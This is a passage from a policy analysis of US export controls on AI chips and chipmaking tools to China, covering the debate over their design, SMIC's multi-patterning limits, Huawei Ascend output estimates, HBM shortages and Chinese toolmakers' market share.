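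Khan and Flynn expected toolmakers to lose little in the long run, because world demand for chips does not depend on where the fabs are, and fabs in other countries would buy the machines that Chinese fabs could not. The short-run cost would depend on where governments set the limit. Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, projected that China's 2021 market for tools would be $9.6 billion for nodes of 45 nanometers and below, but $1.1 billion for 16 nanometers and below. A 16 nanometer limit would therefore cost toolmakers less, but it would also leave China with better chips. Khan estimated that the best chips still allowed under that limit cost about 5 times as much to make and run as leading chips, compared with 25 times under a 45 nanometer limit.

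Khan also proposed a sequence in which governments would first try to slow the growth of China's fabs. If that failed, they would try to slow China's chip designers by withholding design software and licensed designs. If either step kept China dependent on imported chips, governments could then restrict chip exports for particular users and purposes.

He warned that broad chip controls could do irreparable harm to the American chip industry. Private Chinese buyers were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, while the Chinese government was subsidizing its own industry by about $15 billion a year. If a ban redirected even a tenth of that private spending to Chinese companies, they would gain more than they did from the subsidies.

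### Blocking both at once

The Biden administration did not follow Khan's sequence. The public learned in September 2022 that the Commerce Department had restricted sales of Nvidia's and AMD's best AI chips to China without adding new tool controls. Critics responded with an argument much like Flynn's. Gregory Allen set out their argument the following month in CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*.

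According to these critics, Chinese designers had few customers because their chips were worse than Nvidia's, and they could not improve the chips without more customers. Nvidia had about 95 percent of AI chip sales in China by one estimate, and most AI programmers relied on its CUDA software. A ban would hurt Chinese data centers at first, but it would give Chinese designers more customers.

Allen thought this reasoning was sound but applied only to a chip ban by itself. He described the October 7 controls on chips, design software, tools and tool components as four connected parts of one policy, each closing off a way around another.

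If a Chinese designer wins the orders that Nvidia has lost, it will have no easy way to get the chips made. It needs American design software, although it might use pirated copies, and a foundry. The foreign direct product rule lets BIS stop foundries outside China from making the designer's advanced AI chips. The designer can still go to a Chinese foundry, but that foundry needs foreign tools to expand. A Chinese toolmaker could try to supply them, but it would need foreign parts.

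Allen acknowledged that Chinese companies had been stockpiling tools, that American allies had not yet adopted similar rules, and that BIS had not put the AI chip designer Cambricon on the Entity List. The answer to the critics depended on how well the controls on fabs worked, and these were the controls most vulnerable to stockpiling and foreign suppliers.

Allen also disagreed with Khan and Flynn about whether the United States could sell chips to Chinese businesses while keeping the chips from the military. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling advanced Xeon chips to Chinese military supercomputer centers. One of those centers, the National University of Defense Technology, kept building supercomputers with banned Xeons, and Allen wrote that shell companies had helped the military evade the controls. If sellers cannot tell civilian buyers from military ones, Khan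 and Flynn's plan loses its main safeguard.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) described the decision as a bet that weakening China's technology immediately was worth more than keeping leverage for later. In its view, the bet depended on China being unable to develop equivalent technology, which was more certain in the short term than the long term.

BIS kept tightening chip and tool controls together. When it revised the rules in October 2023, it also put two Chinese AI chip designers, Biren and Moore Threads, on the Entity List. Rhodium Group's *All In* explains that the listing threatened their access to foreign foundries such as TSMC, while the tool rules limited what Chinese foundries could offer instead. The same reasoning applies to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). CSIS saw little sense in banning HBM exports to China while selling Chinese companies the tools to make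 it.

### Four premises

The debate rests on four claims:

1. Chipmaking tools are scarce enough to cap the number of AI chips China can make.
2. A ban on foreign AI chips moves Chinese demand to domestic chips, and then to domestic tools.
3. If China can keep importing AI chips, its buyers will remain dependent on them.
4. Lost sales weaken foreign suppliers, which then have less money for research.

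Khan and Flynn rely on all four claims in their proposal, although they thought toolmakers could replace most of their lost sales. Allen's defense of the October 2022 rules rests mainly on the claim that tools are scarce. Many opponents of chip controls rely on the other three claims and say less about tools.

SMIC's slow expansion is one piece of evidence that access to tools limits Chinese output. The company once expected to make hundreds of thousands of 7 nanometer wafers a month, but in December 2024 CSIS put its output in the low tens of thousands. SMIC was still making advanced chips, however, although BIS's under secretary, Alan Estevez, had claimed the controls would shut down that production.

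If a tight cap means Chinese fabs are already making all the chips they can, demand that moves to Chinese suppliers raises prices and profits before it raises output. Chinese companies can spend those profits on developing tools. A ban can therefore add little to Chinese chip production in its first years and still help to lift the cap later.

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, argued that maximizing chip sales would keep Chinese customers "addicted" to American chips and hold back Huawei, according to The Washington Post's *Trump's Nvidia decision puts spotlight on fight over chip exports*. A writer in Just Security, an online policy journal, replied that a chip is a one-time purchase, unlike electricity, which a utility can cut off. Developers can use Nvidia's software now and add Chinese software and chips over time, and Beijing will fund domestic chipmaking whether or not it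 can import chips.

Those who stress lost sales point to the high cost of developing each new generation of chips. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2025) argued that the American market alone could not support that spending, and noted that Nvidia had reported a $5.5 billion loss from the restriction on the H20. That loss does not show whether Nvidia cut its research or fell behind a competitor as a result.

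### A thought experiment with invented numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how these claims fit together. China wants 10 units of AI computing by the fourth year of a policy, and its companies prefer foreign chips when they can get them. Chip controls let only 1 unit through. Chinese fabs could make up to 8 units with foreign tools, but only 2 without them. Foreign suppliers earn $10 from each imported unit and $2 from the tools used to make each domestic unit, unless tool controls block the tool sales.

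| Policy | Imported units | Domestic units | Total computing | Imported share | Foreign suppliers' revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 9 | 1 | 10 | 90% | $92 |
| Chip controls alone | 1 | 8 | 9 | 11% | $26 |
| Tool controls alone | 9 | 1 | 10 | 90% | $90 |
| Both | 1 | 2 | 3 | 33% | $10 |

Under tool controls alone, Chinese fabs make 1 unit even though they could make 2, because buyers still prefer imports. Under both controls, they make as much as they can.

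### Denying computing power

Using both controls is best for this aim, since it leaves China with 3 units instead of 9 or 10. Each control removes more when the other is in place. Chip controls remove 7 units instead of 1, and tool controls remove 6 instead of none. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* argues for using both, calling for a ban on all sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China.

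This result depends on the cap. If stockpiled tools let Chinese fabs make 8 units despite the tool controls, China would have 9 units under both controls, the same as under chip controls alone. Leaks in the chip controls would also raise the total to 9 if smuggling and foreign data centers supplied 7 units instead of 1.

The controls might also depend on each other less than they do in the table. Foreign tools do not guarantee high output, because fabs also need memory, engineers and time. If Chinese fabs could make only 2 units in four years even with foreign tools, chip controls alone would leave China with 3 units and tool controls would add nothing.

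The result could also reverse over time. If the chip ban gave Chinese toolmakers so much business that Chinese fabs could make 9 units by year eight, 1 imported unit would bring China back to 10. The ban would still have limited Chinese computing for several years, which matters more if those years prove decisive for AI.

### Preserving dependence

China would import 90 percent of its computing under either no controls or tool controls alone. If the United States later stopped selling chips, China could replace most of the imports within four years and end up with 9 units if there were no tool controls, but it would have only 3 if there were. The United States could therefore threaten China with a loss of 7 units under tool controls and only 1 without them, so tool controls alone are the best policy for this aim.

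China loses these same 7 units when both controls are in force. Khan and Flynn's approach is to threaten this loss, while the approach Allen described is to impose it immediately. A government cannot do both, because China has no reason to bargain over a cutoff that has already happened.

The tech analyst Ben Thompson also favors selling chips, but he is less concerned with threats. Stratechery's *Tough Decisions and Tradeoffs* summarizes his view that the United States should let China use leading chips so that China depends on Taiwan as much as the United States does. The podcast Sharp Tech discussed his proposal to lift the chip ban while tightening controls on tools.

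The threat of a cutoff is much weaker if imported chips keep working for years afterward. China would keep the 9 units it had already bought and lose only later deliveries and upgrades, so the seller would have given it computing power in exchange for little leverage. The threat would also weaken if China developed its own tools regardless of chip sales. Once its fabs could make 8 units without foreign tools, a cutoff would reduce its supply by only 1 unit, and a government that expected this would do better to impose the ban early.

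Buyers' loyalty matters less than the debate over "addiction" implies, at least while the cap holds. Even if every Chinese company preferred domestic chips, Chinese fabs could supply only 2 of the 10 units, and China would still have to import the other 8. Loyalty to Nvidia's software would matter only once those fabs could make enough chips to give buyers a choice.

### Preserving revenue

Foreign suppliers earn the most, $92, without controls, and almost as much under tool controls alone. Chip controls alone are much less efficient than both controls together. They cost suppliers $66 and deny China 1 unit, while both together cost $82 and deny it 7 units, or about $12 a unit.

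The small difference between no controls and tool controls alone depends on counting only the tools used to make AI chips. Toolmakers also sell machines to China for making phone processors, memory and car chips. If tool controls blocked more than $64 of those other sales, foreign suppliers would earn less under tool controls alone than under chip controls alone.

A Chinese policy of buying domestic chips first would shift the result in the other direction. Without controls, Chinese fabs would supply 8 units and imports would fall to 2, so foreign suppliers would earn $36. With tool controls, Chinese fabs could supply only 2 units, and foreign suppliers would earn $80 from 8 imports. Tool controls would then raise total foreign revenue if toolmakers' other losses stayed below $44, though chip designers would gain and toolmakers would lose. Such a policy is realistic. According to CSIS, Beijing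 reportedly told companies in 2024 to buy fewer Nvidia products.

### Policies between a ban and open sales

Noahpinion's *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate* observes that few people in Washington publicly oppose tool controls, and that the main dispute is about whether to sell China AI chips. In the example, the dispute is over whether to have tool controls alone or both controls. The H200 decision moved American policy partway toward tool controls alone.

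AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes tying the quality of exported chips to the performance of the chips that China makes itself. The United States would try to keep a fixed lead in computing power instead of the largest possible one. The chip limit would also depend directly on the tool controls, because if those controls failed and Chinese fabs used better tools to make better chips, American companies could sell China better chips too.

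## How many AI chips China can make with the tools it has

The first of the four premises, that a shortage of chipmaking tools limits how many AI chips China can make, is only partly right for 2026. Chinese fabs can probably make more processor dies than Huawei can use, because it cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to go with them. The tool controls more clearly affect how powerful each chip is.

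### Printing 7 nanometer chips without EUV

In one exposure, an immersion scanner can print a line about every 72 nanometers at best. A 7 nanometer process needs one about every 40 nanometers. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it has to make these lines in several steps, a method called multi-patterning.

One way is to split the pattern between two masks, each with every second line. The fab prints and etches the first set of lines, coats the wafer with fresh resist, and prints and etches the second set in the gaps. Any overlay error makes some of the gaps too narrow, and neighboring wires can touch.

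The other way, self-aligned double patterning, creates the dense lines from a single exposure. The scanner prints temporary lines that repeat every 80 nanometers. A deposition tool covers them with an even film, and an etching tool removes the film everywhere except on the sides of the lines. The fab then strips away the temporary lines. This leaves two thin walls for each line, repeating every 40 nanometers, which the fab uses as a stencil. Their spacing depends mostly on the thickness of the film rather than on how accurately the scanner aligns exposures. But the walls are continuous, so the fab needs more exposures to cut them wherever the circuit has a gap, and those exposures must be aligned with the walls.

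Doubling the lines a second time makes them repeat every 20 nanometers. A 5 nanometer process needs this second doubling for its finest metal lines, which repeat about every 30 nanometers. SMIC can therefore go beyond 7 nanometers with the scanners it has, but more of the chip's layers need the second doubling, and each of those layers needs more cuts.

Extra passes take up scanner time. Suppose a scanner exposes 4,000 wafers a day, or 120,000 a month. If every wafer needs 40 immersion passes, the scanner can support 3,000 finished wafers a month. At 60 passes, it can support only 2,000. These numbers are invented, but 4,000 wafers a day is well within the capacity of ASML's NXT:1980i, which the company rates at 275 wafers an hour or more.

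Yield, the share of dies that work, also falls. If each of 40 difficult steps leaves 99 percent of the dies intact, 67 percent survive all 40. With 60 such steps, 55 percent survive. The fab also pays for more masks, deposition and etching, and each wafer takes longer to make.

A government that wants the chips badly enough can pay these costs. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) judge that the NXT:1980 scanners can make 7 nanometer processors, and probably finer ones if the fab can ignore the poor economics or offset them with subsidies. They conservatively estimate that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometers and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

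If each wafer needs 60 passes through a scanner, making 60,000 wafers a month would take about 30 of the roughly 350 immersion scanners that @lithos_graphein estimates are operating in China. Many of the 350 print memory or older chips, some belong to foreign companies, and not all are accurate enough for this work. Even so, China does not seem to be short of scanners for AI chips. It also has to keep them running, and Paul Triolo wrote in The Wire China in early 2025 that US officials believed support from ASML and other toolmakers at SMIC's plants was helping SMIC and Huawei continue to make advanced chips.

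Even with multi-patterning, SMIC is still behind TSMC. Epoch AI puts SMIC's N+3 process, its most advanced in mass production, at 113 million transistors per square millimeter. TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia is using for its new Rubin chips, has about 224 million. SMIC's next process, N+4, should be only about 20 percent denser than N+3. Epoch AI places both SMIC processes between 5 and 7 nanometers and expects SMIC to get no further than a 5 nanometer equivalent before the end of the decade.

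### From wafers to accelerators

A standard approximation gives the number of complete dies that fit on a round wafer:

gross dies = π × d² ÷ (4 × S) − π × d ÷ √(2 × S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter in millimeters and S is the die's area in square millimeters. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge.

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, contains two processor dies of about 665 square millimeters each. A 300 millimeter wafer holds about 80 of these dies. If 40 percent work, a wafer yields 32 good dies, enough for 16 accelerators. At that rate, a foundry that uses 10,000 wafers a month can make enough dies for about 1.9 million accelerators a year.

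The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a second limit. If each accelerator needs 8 stacks of HBM and Huawei can get 6 million stacks a year, it can finish only 750,000 accelerators, and the remaining dies go into storage. The die size, the number of dies and the 8 stacks match the real 910C, but the yield, the number of wafers and the supply of stacks are illustrative.

Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, also has two dies, but each measures only about 400 square millimeters. Smaller dies fit more closely on the wafer, and each is less likely to contain a defect. If defects fall evenly across the wafer, the usual formula is:

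yield = e^(−D × A)

D is the number of fatal defects per square centimeter and A is the die's area in square centimeters. If 40 percent of the 910C's dies work, D is about 0.14, and at that rate 58 percent of the 950's dies would work.

SMIC does not publish its yields, and Patel and colleagues say only that they are poor. The table therefore adds a more pessimistic case, adapted from an Epoch AI example that assumes 70 percent of Huawei's small Kirin phone chips work. That implies a D of about 0.26.

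| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of each die | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Gross dies per wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Yield, better case | 40% | 58% |
| Accelerators per wafer, better case | 16 | 41 |
| Yield, worse case | 18% | 35% |
| Accelerators per wafer, worse case | 7 | 25 |
| Yearly output from 10,000 wafers a month | 0.85 to 1.9 million | 3.0 to 4.9 million |

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million accelerators in 2026: 1.07 million 950s and 430,000 910Cs. In the worse case, their dies would take about 8,600 wafers a month, or 11,000 if a fifth of the accelerators fail in packaging. The higher figure is less than a fifth of the 60,000 wafers a month that Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to process. It would be a little over half of SMIC's capacity if SMIC could process only 20,000. Logic would become the tighter limit only if yields were much lower, or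 if phone chips and other designers' accelerators competed heavily for wafers.

Chris McGuire is less confident in SMIC. Huawei's 950 has a lower total processing performance (TPP) than its predecessor, the 910C. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire says this may be a sign that TSMC had made most or all of the 910C's dies and that SMIC could not make such chips in quantity. Epoch AI suggests that Huawei chose smaller dies to raise its yield. Both explanations imply that SMIC struggles with large dies, but using smaller ones addresses the problem well. A 950 has about half the computing power of Nvidia's H100 and a 910C about three-quarters, yet in the table's two cases a wafer of 950s provides between 1.7 and 2.4 times as much computing power as a wafer of 910Cs.

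Huawei also sells dies that miss their target specification. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reports that only a fraction of the 950's dies and memory stacks meet their targets, and that Huawei therefore sorts both into grades and pairs weaker memory with weaker processors. Nvidia sorts only its processors. Sorting both lets Huawei sell more accelerators, but some of them fall short of the advertised performance.

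### Why memory is the tighter limit

Patel and colleagues estimated that Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before BIS restricted HBM exports in December 2024. Each 910C uses 8 stacks, so the stockpile is enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. They expected CXMT to make only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million chips in 2026 if it had enough HBM for every processor die that Chinese fabs could produce.

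Beijing's requests in the 2025 trade talks are consistent with this. According to Patel and colleagues, Chinese officials asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography tools or more access to TSMC. But they may have left out requests they expected Washington to refuse.

Epoch AI arrives at a similar number of accelerators from different inputs. It starts from SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT will increase the number of wafers it starts processing into HBM each month from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026. Epoch allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished accelerator, so most of this growth will not reach customers until 2027. It assigns Huawei three-quarters of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's much smaller output. That is enough HBM for about 240,000 units of the 950DT, the version of the Ascend 950 with HBM.

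The two estimates agree less closely than they seem to. A 910C uses 8 stacks, but a 950DT uses 4, so 240,000 of them contain only 960,000 stacks. If CXMT could make 2 million stacks good enough for the 950DT, Huawei could build up to 500,000 of those chips.

The shortage is only partly due to a lack of tools. CXMT was already processing more than 250,000 wafers of ordinary DRAM a month in 2025, and in Epoch AI's model HBM uses only about 9 percent of its wafers in 2026. According to Patel and colleagues, CXMT lacked good yields and the additional equipment for turning DRAM into HBM. A stack works only if every memory layer and every connection between layers works, so if each of eight layers has a 95 percent chance of being good after bonding, only 66 percent of stacks work.

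Tool controls have slowed CXMT but not stopped it. The Wire China's Triolo reported that BIS essentially ended tool sales to specific CXMT plants when it redefined advanced DRAM in January 2025. But CXMT had stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024. Patel and colleagues add that CXMT could still buy leading machines for making HBM's vertical wires from Japanese suppliers, and could run older bonding machines at lower speeds without much extra cost. The ban on importing finished HBM may therefore have limited Huawei's output in 2026 more than the controls on HBM-making tools did.

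Further controls on chipmaking tools might not reduce Huawei's output of accelerators in the short term, even if SMIC lost some of its scanners, because Huawei already has more processor dies than it has memory for. If foreign HBM became available again, Huawei could use the surplus dies at once.

Huawei's customers have seen the shortage. At its annual conference in September 2026, the company admitted that it could not meet demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in early December the company presented its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, to potential customers and asked them to supply their own HBM.

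### Designing around the shortage

Huawei's main response so far is the 950PR, which has the same processor dies as the 950DT but slower memory, with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second instead of 4. Epoch AI infers that the memory is related to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM used in phones, which CXMT already makes in large quantities. An apparent photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the processors to be HBM.

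Slow memory reduces a language model's speed mainly when the model generates a reply, one token at a time. The model can process many tokens of a user's prompt at once, so Huawei sells the 950PR for processing prompts and keeps its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

Analysts disagree about what memory the 950PR contains. Shan and Patel, who tested one, describe its 128 gigabytes of memory as HBM. If that is right and the memory is Chinese, China's HBM production in 2026 is about five times what Epoch AI estimates. Epoch AI's interpretation fits better with other reporting. Downing (2026) found in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of late November, and that Huawei had not named the source of the HBM it was shipping.

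Huawei is also designing its own HBM and will present a paper on it at a chip conference in February 2027, according to すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026). The design has a 4,096-bit connection to the processor, twice as wide as that of HBM4, the newest standard. Doubling the width lets the connection carry the same amount of data with each wire running at half the speed. This would suit a memory maker whose chips are slower than its rivals'. But a conference paper does not show that anyone can manufacture the design cheaply or in large numbers.

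### Why the estimates differ

Published estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by a factor of four.

| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | 200,000, for all of China | None | Not published |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans, cited by McGuire | 300,000 to 400,000 | None | Company plans |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs | Supply of dies and HBM, with only Chinese HBM in 2026 |
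| McGuire's median case, December 2025 | 400,000 | 1 million | High end of public estimates, then assumed growth |
| McGuire's high case, December 2025 | 800,000 | 2 million | Twice the median case |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Supply of each kind of memory |

Much of the disagreement among estimates for 2025 comes from whether they count chips made with foreign parts. Patel and colleagues included the dies Huawei had obtained from TSMC and its stockpile of HBM, which let it finish far more accelerators than it could have with parts from Chinese factories alone. An estimate of what SMIC alone could support would be lower. McGuire also attributes to SemiAnalysis an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, which is close to what Patel and colleagues forecast for 2026.

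For 2026, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to fall short of a million accelerators without more foreign HBM. They dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. Epoch AI, writing a year later, could include the 950PR, and that one chip accounts for half of its total:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled foreign HBM, and smuggled HBM from 2025 |
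| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Epoch AI regards its smuggling figures as highly speculative, and the 750,000 comes from a press report about Huawei's plans, not a count of shipments. But the total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million. It is also compatible with IDC's count of 572,000 Huawei chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026. Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half to reach the total.

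Epoch AI's estimate is the best available for 2026 because it accounts for several kinds of memory and draws on an extra year of evidence. If the 950PR's memory is Chinese, the estimate implies that Chinese suppliers provided the memory for about 990,000 of the year's accelerators. Huawei will probably have used up its stockpile of foreign memory by the end of the year.

### Huawei's output in computing power

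Huawei trails Nvidia by more in computing power than in number of chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, about four times Huawei's 1.5 million. It measures their computing power in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's rated speed by the H100's. By this measure, Nvidia's chips come to about 23 million and Huawei's to about 880,000. Huawei's total is just under 4 percent of Nvidia's, and no more than 6 percent anywhere within Epoch AI's ranges. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts the gap at a factor of about 25.

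The 990,000 accelerators with Chinese memory are all 950s, each equivalent to about half an H100. Together they amount to roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2 percent of Nvidia's output. Those with Chinese HBM account for about 120,000 H100-equivalents, or half a percent of Nvidia's output.

McGuire reached similar conclusions a year earlier with much simpler assumptions. In his high case, Huawei produces about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The estimates agree much more closely on this percentage than on the number of chips, because Nvidia's lead is so large that doubling Huawei's output hardly reduces that lead.

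Speed on paper probably overstates Huawei's performance, because its software uses its chips less efficiently than Nvidia's does. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C performed 60 percent as well as the H100, while Epoch AI's conversion puts it at about 76 percent. Huawei compares better on memory bandwidth. The accelerators it can make with Chinese HBM have 1.4 percent of the total memory bandwidth of Nvidia's 2026 chips, nearly three times the equivalent figure for computing power.

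Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 accelerators at full speed, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and a newer system links 8,192. This can help Huawei's customers run large models, but it does not add to the total supply. Huawei's estimated 320,000 950DTs would fill only 39 of the larger systems. Data has to pass through shared parts of the network to reach distant chips, so performance depends heavily on how well the software places related work on nearby chips.

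### Ascend chips in use

Satellite images give some idea of where these chips go. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They measured the cooling equipment on and around its buildings and worked out how much heat it could remove, which indicates how much power the servers inside can use. They excluded one zone because its buildings had too little cooling for AI servers. Three of the four remaining buildings showed signs of operation, such as spinning fans and water vapor.

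The Horinger data center holds an estimated 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to about 81,000 H100s (90 percent confidence interval: 36,000 to 141,000). The estimate is based partly on Huawei's estimated past sales, which were used to work out which chips would have been available to fill each building. Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centers in China, though it is far smaller than Colossus 2.

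Because Cottier and Bye relied on sales estimates to identify the chips, Horinger does not provide an independent check on how many Huawei has made. By their estimate, the site would need about 11 percent of the 910Cs sold by March 2026, which is at least plausible for a flagship site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 104,000 H100-equivalents in late December 2026, when the fourth building should open, and 141,000 in early 2028, after another building opens with Ascend 950s.

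DeepSeek's experience shows that the newer chips can run a popular model for paying customers. According to the South China Morning Post, DeepSeek warned when it released its V4 model in April 2026 that it could handle only limited traffic until the second half of the year, when Huawei was due to supply more Ascend 950s. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek expected to cut its prices as production grew.

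On December 1, DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 hardware was handling substantial live traffic for a later model, V4.1 Flash, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Over two hours, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each reply then arrived at about 138 tokens per second. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026) identifies the hardware as the 950DT.

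These are good speeds, but the chips did less work than the length of the requests suggests. Requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens, and the system had already processed and stored 97 percent of them from earlier requests, so the chips had to process only about 2,800 new tokens per request on average. DeepSeek did not say how many Ascend chips it uses or what share of its traffic they carry, and the software it released also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

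Training is harder. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek earlier tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips.

### What could raise the cap

Chinese production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) should grow quickly. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will start 100,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2028, more than three times as many as at the end of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had about 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei could get from Chinese suppliers, and that the ratio should fall to 11 by 2028.

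Huawei would gain less from this than the ratio suggests, because Nvidia's chips are improving too. For each gigabyte of memory, Nvidia's chips had 2.7 times as much computing power as Huawei's in 2026, and Epoch AI expects them to have about 9 times as much in 2028. It therefore projects that Huawei's output from Chinese HBM will reach about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output.

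By then the lithography controls will matter more. SMIC cannot print transistors as densely as TSMC, so Huawei needs more silicon to put the same computing power beside each stack of memory. Larger dies would lower its yields, and more dies per accelerator would use more of SMIC's wafers and make packaging harder. A shortage of logic dies could then return even if SMIC kept all its current tools.

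Epoch AI also considered an optimistic case for 2030, in which Chinese companies start 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30 percent of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, at least 14 times its 2026 output but only 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. The estimate is rough at best because it relies on guesses about a chip whose specifications Huawei has not published.

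Huawei's long-term plan for denser chips is to stack one layer of logic on top of another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips, which are small and run cool, and does not plan to use the technique in an Ascend chip until 2030. Stacking large dies is much harder because both dies have to work and each is more likely to have a defect. At the defect rate in the worse case above, about half of two-layer phone chips would have two good dies, compared with about 1 percent of two-layer chips made from 800 square millimeter dies. Testing dies before joining them would reduce the waste but would not raise the low yield of the dies themselves.

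China can still import most of the machines that bond one chip layer to another. Epoch AI finds that existing controls apply mainly to the tools for making vertical wires through the silicon, and these wires become more important in chips with more than two layers. The December drafts of the US defense bill would extend the controls to advanced hybrid bonding machines, which both LogicFolding and Huawei's new memory design need.

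## Whether chip controls create business for Chinese chip and tool makers

A chip ban could loosen the limits on China's output of AI chips if it gave Chinese toolmakers enough customers. The evidence supports only half of this premise, the second of the four. Chinese buyers have moved from Nvidia to Huawei in large numbers, but those orders explain little of the growth in Chinese toolmaking. The toolmakers were already growing quickly while Nvidia still led the Chinese market, and they grew mostly by supplying production lines for older chips.

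### From a lost Nvidia order to a new machine

Suppose a Chinese cloud company cannot buy Nvidia's chips and orders accelerators from Huawei or Cambricon instead. The designer needs more chips made, so SMIC adds capacity and buys tools, some of them Chinese. The Chinese toolmaker earns money and gets data on how its machine performs in daily production, which it needs to improve the next model.

IDC's shipment figures show buyers in China switching from Nvidia to Huawei. Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer chips there in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped up to 270,000 more. Huawei now has more orders than it can fill. American controls do not explain the whole shift, since Beijing has also discouraged purchases of Nvidia's chips.

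Those orders go to Chinese fabs largely because BIS also restricts TSMC and other foreign foundries from making the chips. BIS has applied that restriction to Huawei since 2020, which pushed Huawei's phone processors toward SMIC as well. SMIC therefore had a reason to expand its 7 nanometer lines before BIS restricted Nvidia.

The orders are also small by a toolmaker's standards. Even with poor yields, the dies for Huawei's estimated 1.5 million accelerators in 2026 take about 11,000 wafers a month. If each wafer needs 60 immersion passes and a scanner exposes 4,000 wafers a day, the work would occupy five or six scanners, which would cost about $400 million at ASML's prices. Replacing every Nvidia chip shipped in China with a Huawei one would take about five more scanners. The accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory, but that takes up only a small part of CXMT's production.

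SMIC must also be willing to risk buying Chinese tools. *China narrows semiconductor equipment gap* (Ma, 2026) reports that making an advanced chip takes more than 1,000 steps. If a new etching machine handled 20 of those steps and ruined 0.5 percent of the dies each time, the fab would lose almost a tenth of its output, which could cost it far more than it saved on the machine. Engineers therefore run test wafers through a new tool, compare them with wafers from the old one, and ask the toolmaker to correct the differences. They repeat this for each process the tool will perform.

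A toolmaker without customers cannot get the feedback it needs to fix the faults that keep customers away. TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment* (2026) identifies the lack of close feedback from fabs as the main barrier for Chinese tools at advanced nodes. A chip ban could help if it made SMIC more willing to test Chinese tools. But it also makes SMIC's advanced wafers more valuable, so SMIC would lose more if an unproven tool ruined them.

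Huawei is trying to overcome that reluctance. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that Huawei is investing in China's lithography suppliers and helping them get their machines into fabs, including SMIC's. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at Bernstein, compares Huawei's role to project management. Huawei's investment is the most direct known link between the chip ban and Chinese toolmaking, because profits from Ascend chips could help pay for it. But Huawei also earns money from phones and telecoms equipment, and it has needed a Chinese source of chips since 2020.

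### Which tools Chinese companies sell

CSET analyzed toolmakers' revenue from 2019 to 2024 using data from the research firm TechInsights, which supplements the companies' self-reported figures with public information and modeling. The table shows how much Chinese companies' share of the world market changed for several types of tool.

| Type of tool | China's share, 2024 | Change since 2019 (percentage points) |
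|---|---|---|
| Testers for linear and discrete chips, which are relatively simple | 69% | +24 |
| Dry stripping, which removes leftover resist | 35% | +17 |
| Dry etching | 11% | +9 |
| Physical vapor deposition | 10% | +9 |
| Chemical vapor deposition | 7% | +6 |
| Atomic layer deposition | Under 1% | None |
| Lithography | Negligible | Negligible |

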